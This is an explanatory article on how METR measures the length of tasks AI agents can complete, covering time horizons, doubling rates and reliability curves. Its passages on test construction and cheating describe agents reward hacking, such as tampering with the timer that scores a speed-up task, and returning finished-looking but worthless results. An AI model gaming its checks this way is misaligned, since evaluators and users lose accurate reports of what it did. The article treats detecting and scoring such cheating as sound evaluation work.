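# How many hours of work can be delegated to an AI agent, and which job tasks are that long

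## What does it mean to delegate an hour of work to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps, using a language model to choose each step and software tools to perform it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. With tools, an agent can also open files, search the web or run code. Researchers often rate agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which they wrote at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An agent that can finish two-hour tasks does not necessarily save anyone two hours of work a day, and people use the word "hours" for at least three different quantities when they talk about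 agents.

### Asking for help and handing over a task

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. For practical purposes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. A separate program, called a scaffold, provides the tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next command. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, stops to ask a question, or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text.

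Suppose a sales analyst has to combine a year of figures from five regional offices, each with its own spreadsheet layout, and write two pages on what changed. She could ask a chatbot for a formula, paste it in, find that it breaks on one office's date format, and ask again. The chatbot speeds up some of the steps, but she is still the one doing the task. Delegation means that she gives an agent the five files and her instructions and gets back the two pages, with nothing left for her except checking and small repairs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the same change as a move from single interactions to delegated tasks, on which an agent can work alone for minutes or hours. (OpenAI sells such an agent, Codex.)

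Much real use falls between the two. The analyst might check after five minutes, see that the agent has mixed up two regions, and tell it so. An intervention is a correction or redirection like this, made while the agent is still working. Anthropic found that people most often interrupt Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. "Context" here means anything the task depends on that the instructions leave out, such as the fact that the northern office reports in thousands or that the sales director dislikes pie charts. An agent that needs five interventions may still produce a good report, but the analyst has had to stay close by, so she has delegated less than the finished report suggests.

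### Three quantities called "hours"

Suppose the report would take the analyst four hours by hand. The agent finishes it in 20 minutes. She spends 15 minutes briefing the agent (finding the files and writing the instructions), 25 minutes checking its work (comparing totals with the originals and reading the text), and 10 minutes fixing a table in which it counted one region twice.

The task length is four hours, the time a skilled person would need to do the job without AI. The agent runtime, the clock time the agent spends working, is 20 minutes. The human hours saved are three hours and ten minutes, which is four hours minus the 50 minutes the analyst spent on the job herself. These numbers can change independently. If the agent had needed three hours and had run while she was at lunch and in a long meeting, she would have saved just as much time. If she had watched the screen for the 20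 minutes, she would have saved only two hours and fifty minutes. If the report had turned out to be useless, she would have saved no time, but the runtime and the task length would have been the same.

Most published figures are for task length or runtime, because hours saved are much harder to observe. In an exploratory analysis of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) calculated the saving by dividing the estimated time for a task without AI by the estimated time with it. For the analyst, that is 240 minutes divided by 50, or 4.8. METR had to infer the time people spent working with the agent from the messages they typed. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) about the limits of its measurements, says that properly converting task length to time saved would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the job by hand. Collecting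 that data would take something like screen recordings.

The time a task would take a person can differ greatly from the time an agent runs, even within the same family of models. At the start of 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly five hours. Yet the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Part of the difference is that in METR's tests nobody interrupts the agent and nothing real is at stake, whereas in daily use the agent pauses for feedback and people interrupt it. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,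 in large part because they take fewer actions. They look fewer things up and often write a piece of code in one go.

Total runtime can also far exceed a human working day, because one person can run many agents at once. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, summed over agents running in parallel. This total does not mean that agents did three days' worth of a researcher's work, because an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour in which it solves the problem.

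Published accounts can confuse these quantities. OpenAI reported in the same publication that more than half of the successful "4-8 hour" tasks of the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. It had sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. Fortune (2026) described them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but the agents may well have finished in a fraction of that time.

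### Whose time counts as the length of a task

People work at different speeds, so the measured length of a task depends on who is timed. David Rein, one of Kwa's co-authors, explained METR's choice in a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 47). He argued that timing random people would not be very informative, because they would never be doing the task anyway. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. For two people who need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Some tasks have no such timings, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities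 (again)*, notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks of different lengths: picking out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script to do it (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours). They judge that a task has to take about an hour before somebody would pay for it as a project on its own.

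METR's professionals know their field but start each task with as little context as a new hire or freelancer. On a small set of real code changes from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a fix that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. A maintainer who spent 50 minutes briefing the agent and checking and fixing its work would lose time, even though the agent had completed what METR counts as a four-hour task. The hours saved depend on how long the job would have taken the person who delegates it.

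Length is also a rough guide to difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that the measure deliberately leaves out expertise. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems but failed at everyday errands with several steps, and length was meant to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Difficulty also rises unevenly with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five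 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The time horizon, and why it needs a success rate

An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. To find it, METR runs the agent on many tasks with known or estimated human times and fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

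The number of hours means very little without the percentage, because agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Many agents can sometimes finish a two-hour task, but probably none can finish every such task every time, so "this agent can do two-hour tasks" is ambiguous. The percentage specifies the success rate at which the task length is measured. That length has to be found by testing, and METR's own researchers find it increasingly hard to pin down for the newest models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

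An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length is also much more reliable on some of them than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Owners who can't tell these groups apart have to check everything, but if they learn to recognise the tasks in the reliable third, they could do far better than 50% with the same agent.

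### What counts as one task

A task's length would be meaningless if short tasks could be added together to make a long one, so METR requires each task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A manager could divide those problems, or a search for a few particular facts in a ten-million-word text, among a thousand people or a thousand copies of an agent, and none of them would need to know what the others had found. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

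The word "trivially" is important in this rule. The analyst could split her report into five clean-up jobs, one for each office, plus a summary. But she would have to work out the split, write five sets of instructions and make sure that all five results used the same definition of a sale. The agents' tasks would be shorter, but she would be doing part of the original task herself by coordinating them.

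### Tasks, instances and shares of working time

Job descriptions use "task" in a broader sense. The main source for research on what people do at work in the United States is O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. Each task is a kind of activity, such as "attend meetings" or "prepare reports", that a worker may do hundreds of times a year. An agent's owner delegates a single instance of a task, such as this month's report or Tuesday's meeting. Task length refers to one instance, while time share is the fraction of a worker's hours that all instances of the activity take up together.

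A task's length doesn't determine its time share. If the analyst works 40 hours a week and writes her four-hour report once a month, the report takes up a little over 2% of her time, and delegating it with a saving of three hours and ten minutes frees less than 2%. Someone else might spend 35 hours of a 40-hour week answering customer emails, at six minutes each. That activity has a time share of almost 90%, but it consists of 350 separate instances. By METR's rule it is a six-minute task, so an agent with quite a short horizon might take over most of the job, provided that it was reliable enough and that briefing and checking took almost no time per email.

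It is not always obvious where one instance of a task ends. A negotiation that takes 30 emails over a month looks like 30 short tasks in an email log. The person negotiating sees one long task, because writing the twentieth email requires knowing what was conceded in the first nineteen. Counting each email as a separate task makes much more of this person's work seem within an agent's reach than counting the whole negotiation as one.

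How much work people can hand to agents therefore depends on how long a task can be before delegation fails, and on how much paid work consists of tasks shorter than that. As Kwa warns in his METR note, the 50% horizon does not determine that maximum length, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

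## How long are the tasks that agents complete in tests?

In early 2025 the best public agent succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By February 2026 METR's estimate for a newer agent had reached about 12 hours, and in November the press reported a full working week. Agents have clearly improved very fast on METR's tests. It is much less clear how many hours the newest ones can manage, because METR has timed few people on tasks that long, and the best agents now fail too few of its tasks to show their limit.

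### From test results to a number of hours

METR starts with a collection of tasks. In the first version, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, which they chose to capture the skills that research and software engineering require. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The remaining 66 were single steps of a programmer's work, lasting one to 30 seconds, which the researchers added to measure models from before 2023.

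Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results, so METR can grade many attempts without a person judging each one. But the tasks leave out most office work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

METR then times people on the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the first version, people made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR averages only the successful times, so failed attempts don't affect a task's recorded length, however long they took. METR had no human timings for 21 of the 169 tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths.

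Before testing a new agent, METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set and fixes spurious failures. It then does six independent runs of each task in a larger test set (Kwa and colleagues used about eight), with limits on time and the amount of text. It repeats tasks because the same agent can take different steps each time and succeed only sometimes. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program has become, and the agent succeeds on these if it reaches a level that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, that level is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

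Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the clock that times it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for such attempts. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve through the successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues assumed that an agent's chance of success, p, depends on the task length, t, in this way:

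p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the exponent is zero and p is one half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the results. METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that many variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

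Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, so its odds of success on four-hour tasks are 1 to 1. Suppose also that its odds improve by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 1.8 to 1 (64%) on two-hour tasks and 3.24 to 1 (76%) on one-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, its chance of success falls to 36%. It reaches an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on tasks of about 47 minutes. METR can therefore calculate both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, without extra tests.

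To estimate how much the answer depends on luck, Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their own data and recalculated the results for each one. For each sample, they randomly drew task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

### From one hour to twelve

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, so an agent could answer hard questions and still be a poor choice for a task that takes an afternoon.

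In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or agents could cheat on it too easily. It also switched to different testing software and retested 14 of the 33 earlier models. The table gives METR's estimates for five of these models and for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026.

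| Model | 50% horizon, first version (95% interval) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the version labelled 1106) | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
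| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

The estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than an hour between the two columns, although the model was the same. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The testing software had a smaller effect. When METR tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a half-hour difference between two models with horizons of this size.

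The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra, who works at METR and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. The upper end of the estimate's interval is more than 12 times the lower end. Anthropic released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the two central estimates would imply that horizons were doubling about every two months. But the intervals overlap too much to infer a rate of progress from these two models alone.

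In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's estimate that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, compared with more than two hours at 50%. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was generally between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same held for Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of two to three hours. This is a rough conversion, and the 12-hour figure is itself uncertain.

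By the spring the suite was running out of hard tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on 8 May, it also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite.

### How fast the horizon doubles

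Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the oldest model, had a horizon of two seconds. An exponential curve, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor in each period, fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but it has seen no slowdown that would let it estimate where the levelling would begin.

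The seven-month doubling time averages over a slow period and a fast one. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days in version 1.1, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The first suite had given 165 days. For models released since 2024, the version 1.1 figure was 89 days. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three if it doubles every seven months, about seven if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days. The choice of starting year therefore affects the estimate more than most of the proposed statistical refinements do.

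Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that they added tasks they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

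A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. This is less of an acceleration than some readers of the press may have thought, or perhaps none. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that task length doubled every four months in the original chart, but the March 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

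The "work week" is also plausible as a central estimate. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours around August. That would be faster than Cotra expected in January, when she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. But 40 hours was already inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks in version 1.1 took about 30 hours, so any estimate of 40 has to rely on the tasks that METR added in November and on its estimates of how long people would need for them. If the figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures have been, an agent that "can finish" week-long tasks would still fail about half of those in the suite.

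METR's record of models is also incomplete. In May 2026 METR said it had no horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its chart as a full list of the most capable systems. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

The trend also depends on where the human times come from. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source programs, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on their own tasks. They suspect that the time labels explain part of the gap. People had labelled the SWE-bench repairs with the time a maintainer of the program would need, which may understate how long an outside contractor takes, particularly on easy repairs.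 That would make the horizons too short for older models, which could do only the easy repairs, and make progress since then look faster than it was.

### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

Of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the other 26. Across the whole suite, according to Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, where the newest agents reach their limits. Long tasks are harder to measure because timing an eight-hour task once takes a professional a full working day, each task typically has about four attempts, and failed attempts don't provide a time.

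METR also needs failures to fit the curve. If an agent solves nearly every task, METR has little information about the task length at which the agent's success rate would fall to 50%. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The lower end is less than half the central estimate and the upper end is more than five times the central estimate, because with so few failed tasks METR can rule out a short horizon much more easily than a long one. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR went from 14 tasks of at least eight hours to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

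Running the agent more often on the same tasks would help much less, because six runs on one task provide far less information than one run on each of six tasks. Fithian and Nguyen calculate that if the runs on a task were independent and METR's curve gave the right chances of success, an agent should get the same result in every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual results were unanimous in 83% of the sets of runs.

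With so few long tasks, how cheating is scored can decide the result. Suppose an agent attempts a group of 16-hour tasks, solves a third of them honestly, cheats on a third and fails the rest. Suppose again that its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 33% and a horizon of about seven hours. Leaving them out gives 50% and 16 hours, and counting them as successes gives 67% and about 36 hours.

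Counting cheating as failure seems the most relevant method for anyone who wants to know how much work they can delegate. An agent that cheats hasn't done the task, and it returns a worthless result that looks finished, which is worse than an honest report of failure. This method may understate what agents are capable of, because an agent that found a loophole might also have been able to do the work without it. Leaving out the runs with cheating also biases the results, since agents may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. It is best to close the loophole and run the task again, and METR revised or removed tasks for this reason in version 1.1.

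### Testing the assumptions behind the curve

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Fithian and Nguyen replaced this straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They used the same spline for all 26 AI systems. In a more elaborate version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, based on which systems had solved it, and accounted for similarities between tasks from the same family.

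They tested these models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curves to four groups and predicting successes in the fifth, and they repeated this for each group. Both spline models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scores. Much of the improvement comes from the stretch between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new figures fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

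For the strongest systems, the splines and the straight line nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt an estimate of five or 12 hours. It matters mainly for the earlier estimates on the chart. But we can't tell from the shorter tasks whether difficulty flattens again, or rises sharply, on tasks longer than those in version 1.1. If one-day and one-week tasks were about equally hard for AI, a rise in the horizon from eight hours to 40 would be much less impressive than it sounds.

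Fithian and Nguyen also calculated a general ability score for each system, based on which tasks it solved, without converting the score back into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), visibly better than the spline-based horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to the systems' relative capabilities than to the number of hours each can handle.

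Both the straight line and the splines rely on METR's human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Each time may be an average of very few attempts, leave out the people who failed, or be an estimate. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the doubling time in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

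The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%, a modest increase given how wide they already were. The horizons would change more if METR's human times were all too long or all too short. If that error were typical of how much people differ in working speed, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

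Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after six, METR records four hours. But the people who gave up would have needed more than six, so the task takes a typical professional longer than four hours, and the horizon of an agent that completes it should be longer too. With this correction, a 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the projects has the opposite effect. It makes the horizons too long, because people who already know the work are several times faster. For someone deciding what to delegate at their own job, this second effect is probably larger.

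These problems undermine the horizons but not the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, an agent with a one-hour horizon really has a two-hour horizon, and one with a four-hour horizon really has an eight-hour horizon. The two agents are still two doublings apart and their release dates haven't changed, so the doubling time is the same. For a similar reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model. An unusually easy selection of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

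An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind. If METR tended to get stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than average professionals would need. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent agents relative to those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. METR's public data isn't enough to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the necessary data.

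## How much shorter is the horizon when the work must be reliable?

METR's headline horizons are the task lengths at which an agent fails half the time. That may be good enough when failures are obvious and harmless, but most people who delegate work want to know how long a task can be if the agent is to fail only one time in 20, or one in 100. METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Anyone who needs a higher rate has to extend a curve beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

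### From 50% to 99% on METR's curve

Without the logarithms, METR's logistic curve is:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the task length, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness (the β of the earlier formula). The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then (H/T)^b. Solving for T gives the horizon at any success rate:

T = H × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

When b is 1, the horizon at a given success rate is the 50% horizon divided by the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the point above which METR called its measurements unreliable in May, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Its horizon is about 51 minutes at 95%, or 19 to 1, and about 10 minutes at 99%, or 99 to 1. If the newest agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, these figures are two and a half times as long, and the 99% horizon is still under half an hour.

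A smaller b makes the drop larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average steepness on METR's first set of tasks that converts to a b of about 0.87, which would cut the 99% horizon in the example from 10 minutes to 5. The newer models look similar. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted the curve to METR's updated data and got a b above 1 for only one of the ten strongest models.

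METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. This describes how difficulty differs between tasks, so the curve doesn't show what goes wrong during a task, or when.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, began with what might go wrong. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. The chance of success then halves with each additional H of task length, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

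p(T) = 2^(−T/H)

If the 50% horizon H is 16 hours, Ord's curve gives a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80% reliability, 71 minutes at 95% and 14 minutes at 99%. These are somewhat longer than the horizons on METR's curve with b = 1. For tasks longer than H, Ord's curve gives the agent a lower chance of success than METR's does. On a 64-hour task, the chance is 6% on Ord's curve and 20% on METR's.

A constant failure rate would arise if a long task were a chain of small steps, the agent had to get every step right, and failures at different steps were independent. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. The steps needn't be equally long or hard, because Ord assumes only that six ten-minute pieces are together as risky as one hour-long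 piece.

Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He did no formal test. His main argument was that his curve is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. His 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, he calculated, an agent could do a task of a given length 99% of the time about four years after an agent first managed it half the time. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported this November, the wait would be a little under two years.

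In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which is his own curve with one more number, k:

p(T) = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were below 1. Because more of the failures happen early, these agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than they would with a constant failure rate. The table shows what the curves imply for the agent with a 16-hour horizon.

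| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, b = 1 | 4 h | 51 min | 10 min | 33% |
| Logistic, b = 0.87 | 3 h 15 min | 33 min | 5 min | 35% |
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 10 min | 71 min | 14 min | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 13 min | 50 s | 35% |

The horizons in the four rows are fairly similar at 80% reliability but very different at 99%. In the reanalysis that Ord accepted, the logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon was 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of failure and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

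Zhao objects to inferring from any of these curves that an agent's failure rate falls as it works. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. Averaged over both groups, the agent succeeds on 73% of four-hour tasks, 58% of eight-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 73% success rate at four hours would drop to 53% at eight and 28% at 16. The average falls more slowly because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy group, and the result looks exactly like a failure rate that falls during each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with b at or below 1 is always compatible with a constant failure rate within every task, and even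 with a rising one.

The dispute matters a lot to someone deciding whether to stop an agent that has been working without trouble for an hour. It hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how often tasks of a given length will fail, because the averages are the same whichever side is right.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR could measure the 99% horizon directly with many tasks of about the right length, which for the agent in the example is ten minutes or less. METR says in its notes on the measure that it is harder to design such short tasks and to measure how long people take on them, and that the result would depend much more on choices of method and on occasional broken tasks.

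Success rates near 99% are hard to measure. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 100 different tasks without a failure, which would make it look perfect. If one task in 100 has misleading instructions or a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent scores 99% and an agent with a true rate of 99% scores 98%. METR removed or revised 68 tasks in its January update, mostly for faults of this kind. On the logistic curve with b at 1, the difference between 98% and 99% is a factor of two in task length.

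Published 99% figures are therefore extrapolations. When the best agent had a 50% horizon of about an hour, the research organisation Epoch AI extended METR's curve to estimate a 99% horizon of less than a minute, but warned that the data at such success rates were poor. The extrapolation also crosses task lengths of two to 30 minutes, where METR's curve fits worst. An agent's success rate barely changes across that range, so a tiny change in the required rate could move its horizon from half an hour to two minutes.

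Even a correct 99% figure could mislead, because it is an average over tasks. The agent might fail once in every hundred attempts at any task, or it might do 99 kinds of task perfectly and always fail at the hundredth. How the average is defined matters even at lower success rates, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. In an analysis by Jonas Moss that Zhao summarises, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to the average over all tasks of that length.

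### Tasks that an agent always solves, or never does

GPT-5 is between these two extremes. Of the tasks near its 50% horizon, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. Trying again after a failure may therefore work on some tasks but not on others.

Suppose a user hands over 30 tasks of this length: ten that the agent always solves, ten that it never solves, and ten that it solves half the time. The agent solves 15 on the first attempt, a 50% success rate. A second attempt at the 15 failures solves only two or three more, because ten of them are tasks the agent never solves. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, the second attempt would solve seven or eight. The chance that a retry works is one in six after the first failure and one in ten after the second, and ten tasks will never get done however often the user retries. Someone also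 has to spend time checking the results to find the failures before each retry.

The same pattern makes success more informative. Before the first attempt, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on any one of these tasks. If it succeeds once, the chance that it will succeed again on the same task is 83%, rising to 90% after two successes and 94% after three. If it fails the first time, the chance drops to 17%. A user with the same kind of task every week can therefore find out within a few tries whether the agent does it reliably, and can delegate some two-hour tasks even though the agent's average success rate on tasks of that length is only 50%. A user with a one-off task has no earlier results to judge by.

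Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Averaged over the models, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be more than five times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally risky and each run were independent, assuming a logistic curve with slope b = 1. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the observed ratio gives nearly seven hours, while those assumptions give about three.

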